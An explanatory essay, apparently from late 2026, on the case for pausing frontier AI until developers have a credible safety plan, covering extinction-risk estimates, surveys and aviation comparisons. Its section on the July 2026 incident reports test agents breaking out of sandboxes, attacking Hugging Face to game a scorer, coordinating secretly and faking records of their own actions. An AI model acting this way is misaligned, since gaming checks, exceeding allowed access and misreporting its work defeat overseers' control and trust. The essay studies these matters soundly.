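# The argument for pausing frontier AI development until developers have a credible safety plan

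## What does the argument say?

A few companies train the world's most capable AI systems, and some of their employees think that later systems could kill everyone and say that nobody yet knows how to prevent it. Critics conclude that a company in that position should stop training more capable systems until it can convincingly explain how it will keep them safe. The demand goes back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI labs to halt for six months in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The demand returned with more force in September 2026, after a public exchange between two researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

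### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. In the thread, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought many people at OpenAI kept building it because they had not absorbed the stakes. He wrote that his colleagues at Anthropic had, but that they expected nobody else to act responsibly and so felt they had to build it first. Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which makes it hard to read the thread as an advertisement for Anthropic's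 technology.

Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*) and that it was not clear the company was on course to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only methods that can "nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

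Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not a company forecast, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) notes. He granted that the risk is high and that a plan is missing, but he did not say that Anthropic should stop, and he stayed in his job. An argument from those two admissions to a duty to pause needs further premises, and most of the dispute is about them.

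### The terms

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached.

An *existential risk* is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. Hubinger's 10% covers only extinction, so an estimate that also includes futures in which people survive but lose control should be at least as high.

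*Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Developers cannot simply write the right aims in. As Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, explain, an automated training process sets the billions or trillions of numbers that determine a model's behavior, and nobody can say with certainty from those numbers why the model made a given choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. (They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors a worldwide halt.)

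*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, but several companies say they intend to. *Recursive self-improvement* happens when AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that this was starting to happen across the industry.

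In a follow-up post, Hubinger called the risk from present models low. This is consistent with the rest of his position because he worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Anthropic has said this process is happening faster than it expected. If Hubinger is right, harmless behavior by today's models is weak evidence about how later systems will behave, and those systems may be only a few rounds of automated research away.

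### The premises

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should maybe stop. This is about the shortest form of the argument. The full version is as follows.

1. The existential risk from training ever more capable AI is high.
2. No one may impose so high a risk on others without a credible plan to reduce it.
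3. Frontier developers have no such plan.
4. A pause would help to produce one, or would avert the harm.
5. So frontier developers should pause until they have one.

In this argument, a *credible safety plan* is an account of how a developer will keep its future systems safe. It must be good enough to convince a competent outsider, which is a much lower standard than proof.

Premise 1 rests largely on estimates like Hubinger's. Testing it means asking how likely developers and researchers think a catastrophe is, and how much to trust such estimates of an unprecedented event.

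Premise 2 is the argument's main moral claim. Proponents usually illustrate it with a pilot who will not take off with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Scher and colleagues compare AI with the nuclear industry, where, they say, societies insist on strict safeguards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Whether the premise holds depends partly on whether the pilot comparison is sound and whether AI's benefits could justify the risk anyway. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, a delay would also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

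Hubinger's own sentence supports premise 3, though it is stronger evidence about Anthropic than about anyone else. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came close to saying the same thing that week. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". That admission is about speed, so someone could accept it and still think that a slower developer already has an adequate plan. The premise therefore depends on what would count as a credible plan and whether any developer has one.

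Under premise 4, a pause could help in either of two ways, which need separate tests. First, researchers might use the time to do the missing safety work. Second, even if they learned nothing, a pause would avert the harm for as long as it lasted, because a system that nobody has trained cannot kill anyone. The second claim holds only if nobody else trains the system in the meantime. According to the *displacement objection*, when a careful developer stops, development moves to less careful ones and the total risk rises.

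People disagree about how much the argument depends on premise 4. If premise 2 is a rule about what a developer itself may do, premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that carrying on is wrong, whether or not a pause would have good effects. But if the rule is meant to make the world safer, a pause that only changes who builds the dangerous system achieves nothing, and the conclusion fails without premise 4. Whether "someone else would build it anyway" is an excuse also depends on which reading is right. Mowshowitz leans toward the first, and one of his headings describes building something that might kill everyone as "deontologically evil", meaning wrong in itself, whatever would have happened otherwise. The essayist Scott Alexander, whom he is answering, worries mainly about what happens if careful developers stop and the race continues.

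Premise 2 also puts the burden of proof on developers, a point on which frontier developers and their critics disagree. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". By this standard, a developer that is hopeful but has no plan may continue until it concludes that AI can't be built safely. Premise 2 requires the same developer to stop until it has good grounds to think that AI can be built safely. Coxon sides with the critics, writing that an attempt to rush alignment "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

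### Pause, pacing and ban

A *pause* is a halt to training more capable models, for a set time or until developers meet some condition. People can keep using existing models. *Pacing* is slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by over a thousand employees of frontier companies, was more cautious. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberate pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

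A *ban* is a legal prohibition with no end date. It may still have a release condition, in which case it differs little from a pause. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence disagree about which one it calls for. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His remark appears in the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (2026).

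A ban on superintelligence would probably also stop the development of much weaker systems. Nobody knows how much training it takes to reach a dangerous level of capability, so the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted to implement such a ban sets a low limit. It would forbid any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. Although superintelligence does not exist, the treaty would require every frontier developer to pause.

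Pauses also differ in whether they depend on what others do. A *unilateral pause* is a pause by one developer or country, whatever the others do. Alexander calls the campaign for it "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and he opposes it but supports work toward a global pause. A *conditional pause* is a commitment to pause if the other leading developers or countries do the same. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's position in June 2026 was that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others.

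Some proposals combine the two. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that AI research and development pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then continue slowly if negotiations fail. Coxon was hopeful about pacing agreements between American labs, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities. He did not call on Anthropic to stop alone.

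The conclusion above leaves open whether developers are obliged to pause unilaterally or only if others do. People who read premise 2 as a rule about conduct will tend to favor a unilateral pause, while those who care only about the total risk may accept every premise and still favor pausing only if others join.

### Until when?

A pause that lasts until developers have a credible safety plan is different from a halt of fixed length, and the letter of March 2023 contained elements of both. Its signatories, eventually more than 30,000 of them, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety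 protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". As a general principle, the signatories held that developers should build powerful AI only once there is well-justified confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and that the greater the potential effects, the greater the confidence must be. They did not say what should happen if six months passed and nobody had written adequate protocols.

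The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It sets no end date for the prohibition, which is "not lifted before" two conditions hold.

| | Letter, March 2023 | Statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
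| Minimum length | Six months | None given |
| Safety condition | Shared protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt | Broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable |
| Who judges safety | Independent outside experts, who audit and oversee the protocols | Scientists at large |
| Public consent | Not a condition for resuming | Strong public buy-in |

The 2025 signatories would restrict less at first. A company could train a successor to its current model and still comply with the bare wording, as long as the result was not superintelligence. But their condition for ending the halt is much harder to meet. A committee of experts might finish a set of protocols within a year or two, whereas a broad consensus has to form among scientists who do not yet agree on how large the danger is. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt on these terms could last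 decades.

Lifting the prohibition would also require public buy-in. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would stay in place until the public also wanted superintelligence developed. Premises 1 to 4 don't support this condition. It needs a separate argument about who is entitled to make a decision that affects everybody, which the 2023 signatories had hinted at when they objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The institute's own poll, which Hardin reports, found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

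Somebody also has to declare that a consensus exists. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers giving this task to a scientific council, but notes that the council and the governments that signed the agreement may weigh dangers such as mass unemployment and rogue AI differently. One remedy it suggests is a fixed list of technical problems, modeled on the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, whose solution would provide a foundation for safe development. Checking whether those problems had been solved would be much easier than checking whether a consensus existed, but safety would then depend on having picked the right problems.

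Compared with these, "until they have a credible safety plan" is a fairly modest condition. It requires only a plan that would convince a competent outsider, not a consensus or a public mandate. People close to the industry have since proposed their own conditions for ending a slowdown. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until "shared safety bars are established". Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and until 2026 head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, would probably slow down now, until the security, governance and risk management needed to slow down later, when it matters most, are in place. He made the case in the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Under his condition, developers could return to full speed before alignment is solved, as long as someone could stop them.

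## How likely do developers and researchers think a catastrophe is, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is one person's guess, and premise 1 needs more support than that. Other insiders have given estimates, and several groups have surveyed hundreds or thousands of AI researchers. The estimates are hard to compare without knowing what outcomes these people fear.

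### How people could lose control of AI

Developers train a model by giving it tasks and strengthening whatever behavior scores well. The score is only a proxy for what they want, and a model can often raise it without doing what they want. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets repeatedly for points and never finished the race.

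The kind of training that causes no concern in a boat race is more worrying in a far more capable system. Scott Alexander argues in *The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that such a system would try to complete the task in front of it, repeat the kinds of action that had worked before, and gain capabilities that make it more successful in general. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any task, so the system could have a reason to deceive its overseers or resist shutdown even though nobody gave it a hostile aim.

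An AI would also need the means to cause a catastrophe. Companies already let AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). David Krueger, who runs the AI risk nonprofit Evitable, told the newspaper that people increasingly let AI decide even whom to kill in a war. In the worst scenario, recursive self-improvement runs faster than people can follow, until nobody can control the resulting AI.

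People could also cause a catastrophe on purpose, for example by using AI to design a biological weapon. Only some of the estimates below include that danger.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them in isolated virtual computers, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Although no human had directed them to, the models found a way onto the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

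OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Agents noted in their written reasoning that this was outside their task, but took part anyway. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' own actions. The fakes the investigators found were small tests meant to fool the scorer, not people.

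This is reward hacking on a larger scale than the boat race, and OpenAI thinks it can partly trace where the behavior came from. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, complex cheating became more common, and the training then reinforced it.

People who agree on these facts still disagree about what they mean. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for AI developers, told Fortune (2026) that the attack was "clear evidence that society currently doesn't know how to build them fully safely". Alexander called it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in unintended ways. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued that systems in this test are built to get around restrictions and break into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness, not a rogue agent. In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026)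 compares the episode to crash-testing cars without seatbelts or airbags and then being shocked at what happens to the dummies.

Newport is right that OpenAI was sloppy. It had set impossible tasks, and in late May one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages for each other, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't know what that meant. Still, each agent's assigned task was to break into one program, not to organize in secret or attack another company. Hanania's crash-test comparison also leaves this out, since a car in a crash test stays on the track. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, later testified that the agents had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations". If so, the checks developers use to find such behavior had missed it.

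So the incident is fairly good evidence that training can produce aims nobody intended and that agents will act on them, but much weaker evidence that AI could overpower humanity. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and Hugging Face cut them off within days. Wijk and colleagues also didn't examine whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances. The researchers had six days and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

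### What insiders have said

The best-known figures answer different questions, although news reports often list them together.

Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", as the outlet recalls in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Scher and colleagues cite another of his estimates, a 10% to 25% chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase mentions extinction. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more in a video made public in September 2026 and called that "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

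Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has given several estimates of the risk from AI. In 2024 he said he thought the existential risk was "more than 50 percent". Axios cites him for a 10–20% chance of extinction. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). These estimates cover different outcomes and periods, so they may not conflict, but he doesn't hold any of them very firmly.

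Paul Christiano separated the outcomes more carefully than most. In 2023 he gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. More than half of that 46% was for futures in which most people survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists only the 46%, next to other people's estimates of extinction, though it warns that definitions of "doom" vary. In September 2026 Christiano gave no number, but said he expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it", and then "most people could die".

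Coxon went further on 5 October, a month after he resigned, when he told the New York City Council that, on the current path, it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in extinction. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk was.

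The estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* range from below 0.01%, given by Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, to 99.9%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Averaging a list like this would be pointless, because people get onto it by publicly stating a striking opinion. Surveys are at least meant to include people who haven't done that.

### What the surveys found

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In summer 2022, 738 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences responded to its survey. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors from six such venues, and 2,778 replied. The group did not yet have results from a 2024 round when it wrote its *FAQ* on the method. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel of AI experts a related question in May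 and June 2026.

| Year | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI that outperforms humans turns out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2023 | Human inability to control AI causes the same | 10% | – |
| 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% | – |
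| 2026 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | – |

A median of 5% means that at least half the researchers gave 5% or more, not that 5% of them expect a disaster. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. AI Impacts reports in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that 9% of the 2022 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more. Their answers alone account for at least 4.5 of the 14 percentage points in the mean. Writers can therefore correctly cite either 5% or 14% from the same answers to the same question. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but only the mean reflects how high the minority's answers were.

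Researchers who were asked about extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI gave a median of 10%, twice the median among those asked about AI advances in general. The two results are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster and can't be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the answers evidently depend on wording. People probably find a disaster easier to imagine when the question describes how it would happen.

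A third way to arrive at a 10% figure is to count the respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. In 2022, 48% did, and in 2023, after AI Impacts had invited authors from more venues, 38% did.

The results could also be distorted if worried people were more likely to reply, as only 15% of those invited did. AI Impacts answers this concern well. Its invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median of 5%. But this raises another doubt, because it means many of the estimates come from people who have barely considered the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that many AI experts know machine learning well but have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Surveying only people who have studied the risk wouldn't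 solve this, since many of them took up the subject because it worried them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% when researchers asked the audience of a Harvard event on the topic almost the same question.

A stronger reason for doubt is that the answers can depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, enough to turn 5% into about one in twenty million. Perhaps many people who say 5% just mean "small". AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this effect, and that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. It also points out that respondents who have thought a lot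 about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, whereas their numbers should be lower if 5% were just a careless way of saying "small".

The most recent of these surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, asked about a more concrete outcome. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. This excludes a loss of control that kills no one but presumably includes a plague that people made with AI's help. Assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert put the risk at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Hubinger's estimate is well above these even though they assume rapid progress, because he gives a higher probability to a far worse event within ten years.

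### What kind of number this is

An insurer who puts the yearly chance of a house fire at 0.3% bases that figure on records of past fires. There are no such records for human extinction, so a 10% estimate can only be a degree of belief. Someone who gives that estimate would be about as surprised by extinction as by drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. We can check whether about a tenth of a forecaster's 10% predictions come true, but only over many forecasts, and no one has a track record of predicting human extinction. Axios describes the 10% heard inside AI companies as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. When an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, for a figure in 2011, he said, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this."

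AI Impacts argues that people should still give numbers, because any decision about AI, including a decision to carry on, already relies on a guess about the danger, and a guess made openly by many informed people is often better than an unstated one. It also warns against acting on the exact figures, and instead treats them as a reason for more serious analysis.

The numbers have another weakness, which matters more to the case for a pause. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object to single estimates because such estimates mix the danger of the technology with a prediction of how society will respond. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone half the time, but is 90% sure that governments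 will step in first. If stopping it removes the danger, the overall estimate is 5%. That 5% is no reason for governments not to step in, because it assumes they probably will. Premise 1 is about the risk if developers continue, so the relevant figure is 50%. Coxon and Christiano stated the conditions their estimates assumed, but Hubinger did not, and most survey respondents had no chance to.

### The case that the risk is small

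Newport published *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* the day after Coxon resigned. He argues that talk of "AI" killing people hides how narrow the danger is. An agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents safely, and he notes that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work without finding one high-severity incident. The agents that worry him have hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, few or no limits on what they may do, and days to run unsupervised. He thinks AI companies could stop developing these with almost no loss of revenue. He also doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are more uneven and limited than the companies suggest.

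Much of this is compatible with Hubinger's view, since he also considers present models low-risk. They disagree about what comes next, and Newport's position on that is itself a forecast, which has become harder to defend. Axios describes dramatic progress over the past year in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research, and the Los Angeles Times notes that AI systems are already solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The narrow class may also grow, since OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anybody can download, to soon match the capabilities of those in the July incident. Although Newport rejects the extinction estimates, he wants companies to stop racing to strengthen long-running, unsupervised agents, which is close to a partial pause.

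Other sceptics object that the story is vague on the most important points. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be disprovable. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says a pathogen is hard to make because the sequence, the temperature and the order of the steps all have to be right. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that an AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. That explains who would do the work, but doesn't answer Xing's point that it usually fails. Even a pathogen that killed very many people might leave survivors. These are good reasons to consider extinction much less likely than catastrophe. They are less reassuring about a permanent loss of control, which doesn't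 require anyone to make a virus.

Some people suspect that the warnings are advertising. Hubinger wrote his post weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and Axios reports that many readers took it for fear marketing. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since recorded videos insisting that their fear is sincere. Anthropic also plans to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though companies list every conceivable danger in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. Legg's remark is better evidence of sincerity, because in 2011 there was no product to sell. Even if the warnings are sincere, the people giving them could share a mistaken belief. Newport suspects that the companies' leaders are driven by an ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it.

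*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial that The Korea Times published in October 2026, says that extinction scenarios are far from an expert consensus, citing the International AI Safety Report, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Stanford's AI Index. The surveys support this claim, and it is a good reply to anyone who presents 10% as the view of the field. But there is no expert consensus that the risk is negligible either. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20% in 2023.

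### If the estimates run from under 1% to over 50%

Someone who doesn't know whom to believe might give each side some weight. If the pessimists put the risk at 50% and the optimists put it at practically zero, a person who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the pessimists are right should put it at about 10%. To get below 1%, that person would have to be more than 98% sure that the pessimists are wrong, which is a lot of confidence to have about a technology that nobody has built yet.

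A simple average of risk estimates depends mostly on the highest ones. Averaging LeCun's 0.01% with a pessimist's 50% gives 25%. Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low estimates as much influence as very high ones, and the same two figures then give about 1%. There is no agreed way to choose between these methods when the forecasters have no track record, and someone holding an opinion is not enough reason to give it weight. The spread of opinion therefore does not establish any particular figure, such as 10%, but it does make it hard to be confident that the risk is tiny.

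The pause argument can start from what frontier developers' own leaders believe, which puts those developers in a different position from an undecided outsider. Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, and his head of alignment science puts the chance of extinction above 10%. They may be wrong and LeCun may be right, but they can't use LeCun's estimate to defend continuing development unless they come to believe it.

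## Does the comparison with a pilot show that the risk is too high to take?

Under premise 2, no one may impose such a high risk on others without a credible plan to reduce it. Most people who find this obvious are thinking of an airplane. No airline would sell tickets for a flight with a 10% chance of crashing, and no pilot would agree to fly it. How far the comparison applies to AI depends on which version people use and on how much AI development resembles a flight.

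### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison became popular through *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a New York Times essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023). Yuval Noah Harari is a historian, and the other two founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit. The three asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance it will crash and kill everyone on board. They took the numbers from AI Impacts' 2022 survey and wrote that technology companies were racing "to put all of humanity on that plane".

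The people who answered that survey had not necessarily built the AI systems that the plane stands for. The essay described them as researchers behind the leading AI companies, but AI Impacts had chosen them because they had published at machine learning conferences. Later versions of the comparison strayed further from the survey. Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023), a column in the Philippines, attributed the figure to researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to", as if they had run the survey themselves. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, a page by a group that campaigns for a halt, asks whether you would join a test flight when airplane engineers think there is a 14% chance that it will crash. The survey's mean was 14%, and its median was 5%.

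By September 2026 the comparison had become more accurate, because Hubinger works for a company that is building the plane. About two weeks after his post, a reader's letter in The Salt Lake Tribune, *I don't want a ticket on AI Airlines!* (2026), described a ticket for a flight with a "10%-plus" chance of killing everyone aboard. In November the blogger BrooklynDad_Defiant!, in *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* (2026), had a flight attendant give the warning, linked it to Hinton's 10–20% estimate and said he would get off.

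### The passenger and the pilot

All of these are about what a passenger would do, which is a question of prudence that people can reasonably answer differently. Someone fleeing a war might board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, and would wrong nobody by doing so. People's answers are decent evidence of what risks most people would agree to, but they don't settle what a developer may do to people who have not agreed.

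The better question is whether a pilot who believes the plane has a 10% chance of crashing may take off with other people aboard. It makes no difference that the pilot is also aboard or is unusually willing to take risks. Economist Noah Smith (2026) makes a similar point in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, where he imagines a salesman whose microwave oven has a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race. Smith would show the salesman out and then call the FBI. Customers can protect themselves from an ordinary bad product by not buying it, but the call to the FBI makes sense because this oven endangers everybody else too.

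The pilot version is also less vulnerable to doubts about the estimates. A pilot who thought the risk was 10% and took off anyway would have acted recklessly, even if mechanics later found nothing wrong with the plane. The comparison is weaker against a developer whose leaders sincerely think the danger is negligible, because critics would then have to argue that the leaders formed that belief carelessly.

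In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) describes a similar case. A taxi reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift, and the driver asks the family in the back whether to try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release a new model. He sees three important differences: nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from AI, the stakes are vastly greater, and Altman does not ask the people he would put at risk, as the driver does. He thinks all three call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver.

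The point about stakes is less clear than he suggests, because AI's possible benefits are also far greater than saving five minutes. A family that refuses to jump the bridge to save time might accept the same 1% risk to get a dying child to a hospital. Much of the force of the taxi and plane examples comes from how little the passengers would lose by waiting.

### What other fields allow

European rules for large airplanes limit the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition to one in a billion per flight hour, according to the aviation training company Sassofia (2024). Regulators call a failure this rare "extremely improbable", which Sassofia explains means that engineers do not expect it to happen even once in the working life of all the airplanes of that type. The US regulator, the FAA, has long used the same phrase for catastrophic failures, for example in *AC 25.1309-1A*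 (1988).

The limit of one in a billion applies to each separate way a plane can fail. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it comes from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of a plane's systems together. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each may account for a hundredth of that, or one per billion hours.

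The whole-aircraft objective allows a risk of 10 × 1/10,000,000, or one in a million, on a ten-hour flight. A 10% risk is 100,000 times as high. Comparing 10% with the limit for a single failure condition gives a factor of 10 million, but this is unfair to AI developers because Hubinger's 10% covers every way AI could kill everyone.

Other fields are less strict. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of a one-in-10,000 chance per year of severe damage to a reactor's core, and reactors have containment buildings to keep the radiation in if the core melts. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, on their book's website, that NASA accepts at most a 1-in-270 chance that a launch will kill its crew, and that the crew are volunteers.

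| Risk | Highest acceptable probability | How many times higher 10% is |
|---|---|---|
| One given catastrophic failure on a ten-hour flight | 1 in 100 million | 10,000,000 |
| Fatal failure of any system on a ten-hour flight | 1 in 1 million | 100,000 |
| Igniting the atmosphere (Arthur Compton's threshold) | 3 in 1 million | about 33,000 |
| Core damage in ten years of running a reactor | about 1 in 1,000 | about 100 |
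| Death of the crew in a NASA launch | 1 in 270 | 27 |

The figure of 100,000 comes from comparing a ten-hour flight with a ten-year forecast. A decade has about 88,000 hours, so a 10% risk is slightly more than one in a million per hour, or about eleven times the aviation objective. This hourly comparison understates the risk from AI, because nobody spends a decade in the air. For someone who flies 50 hours a year, the objective allows a yearly risk of one in 200,000. Hubinger's figure is roughly 1% a year, which is 2,000 times as high. The multiple can therefore be anything from about ten to 100,000, and people who quote one should explain how they calculated it. The risk is too high by all these measures.

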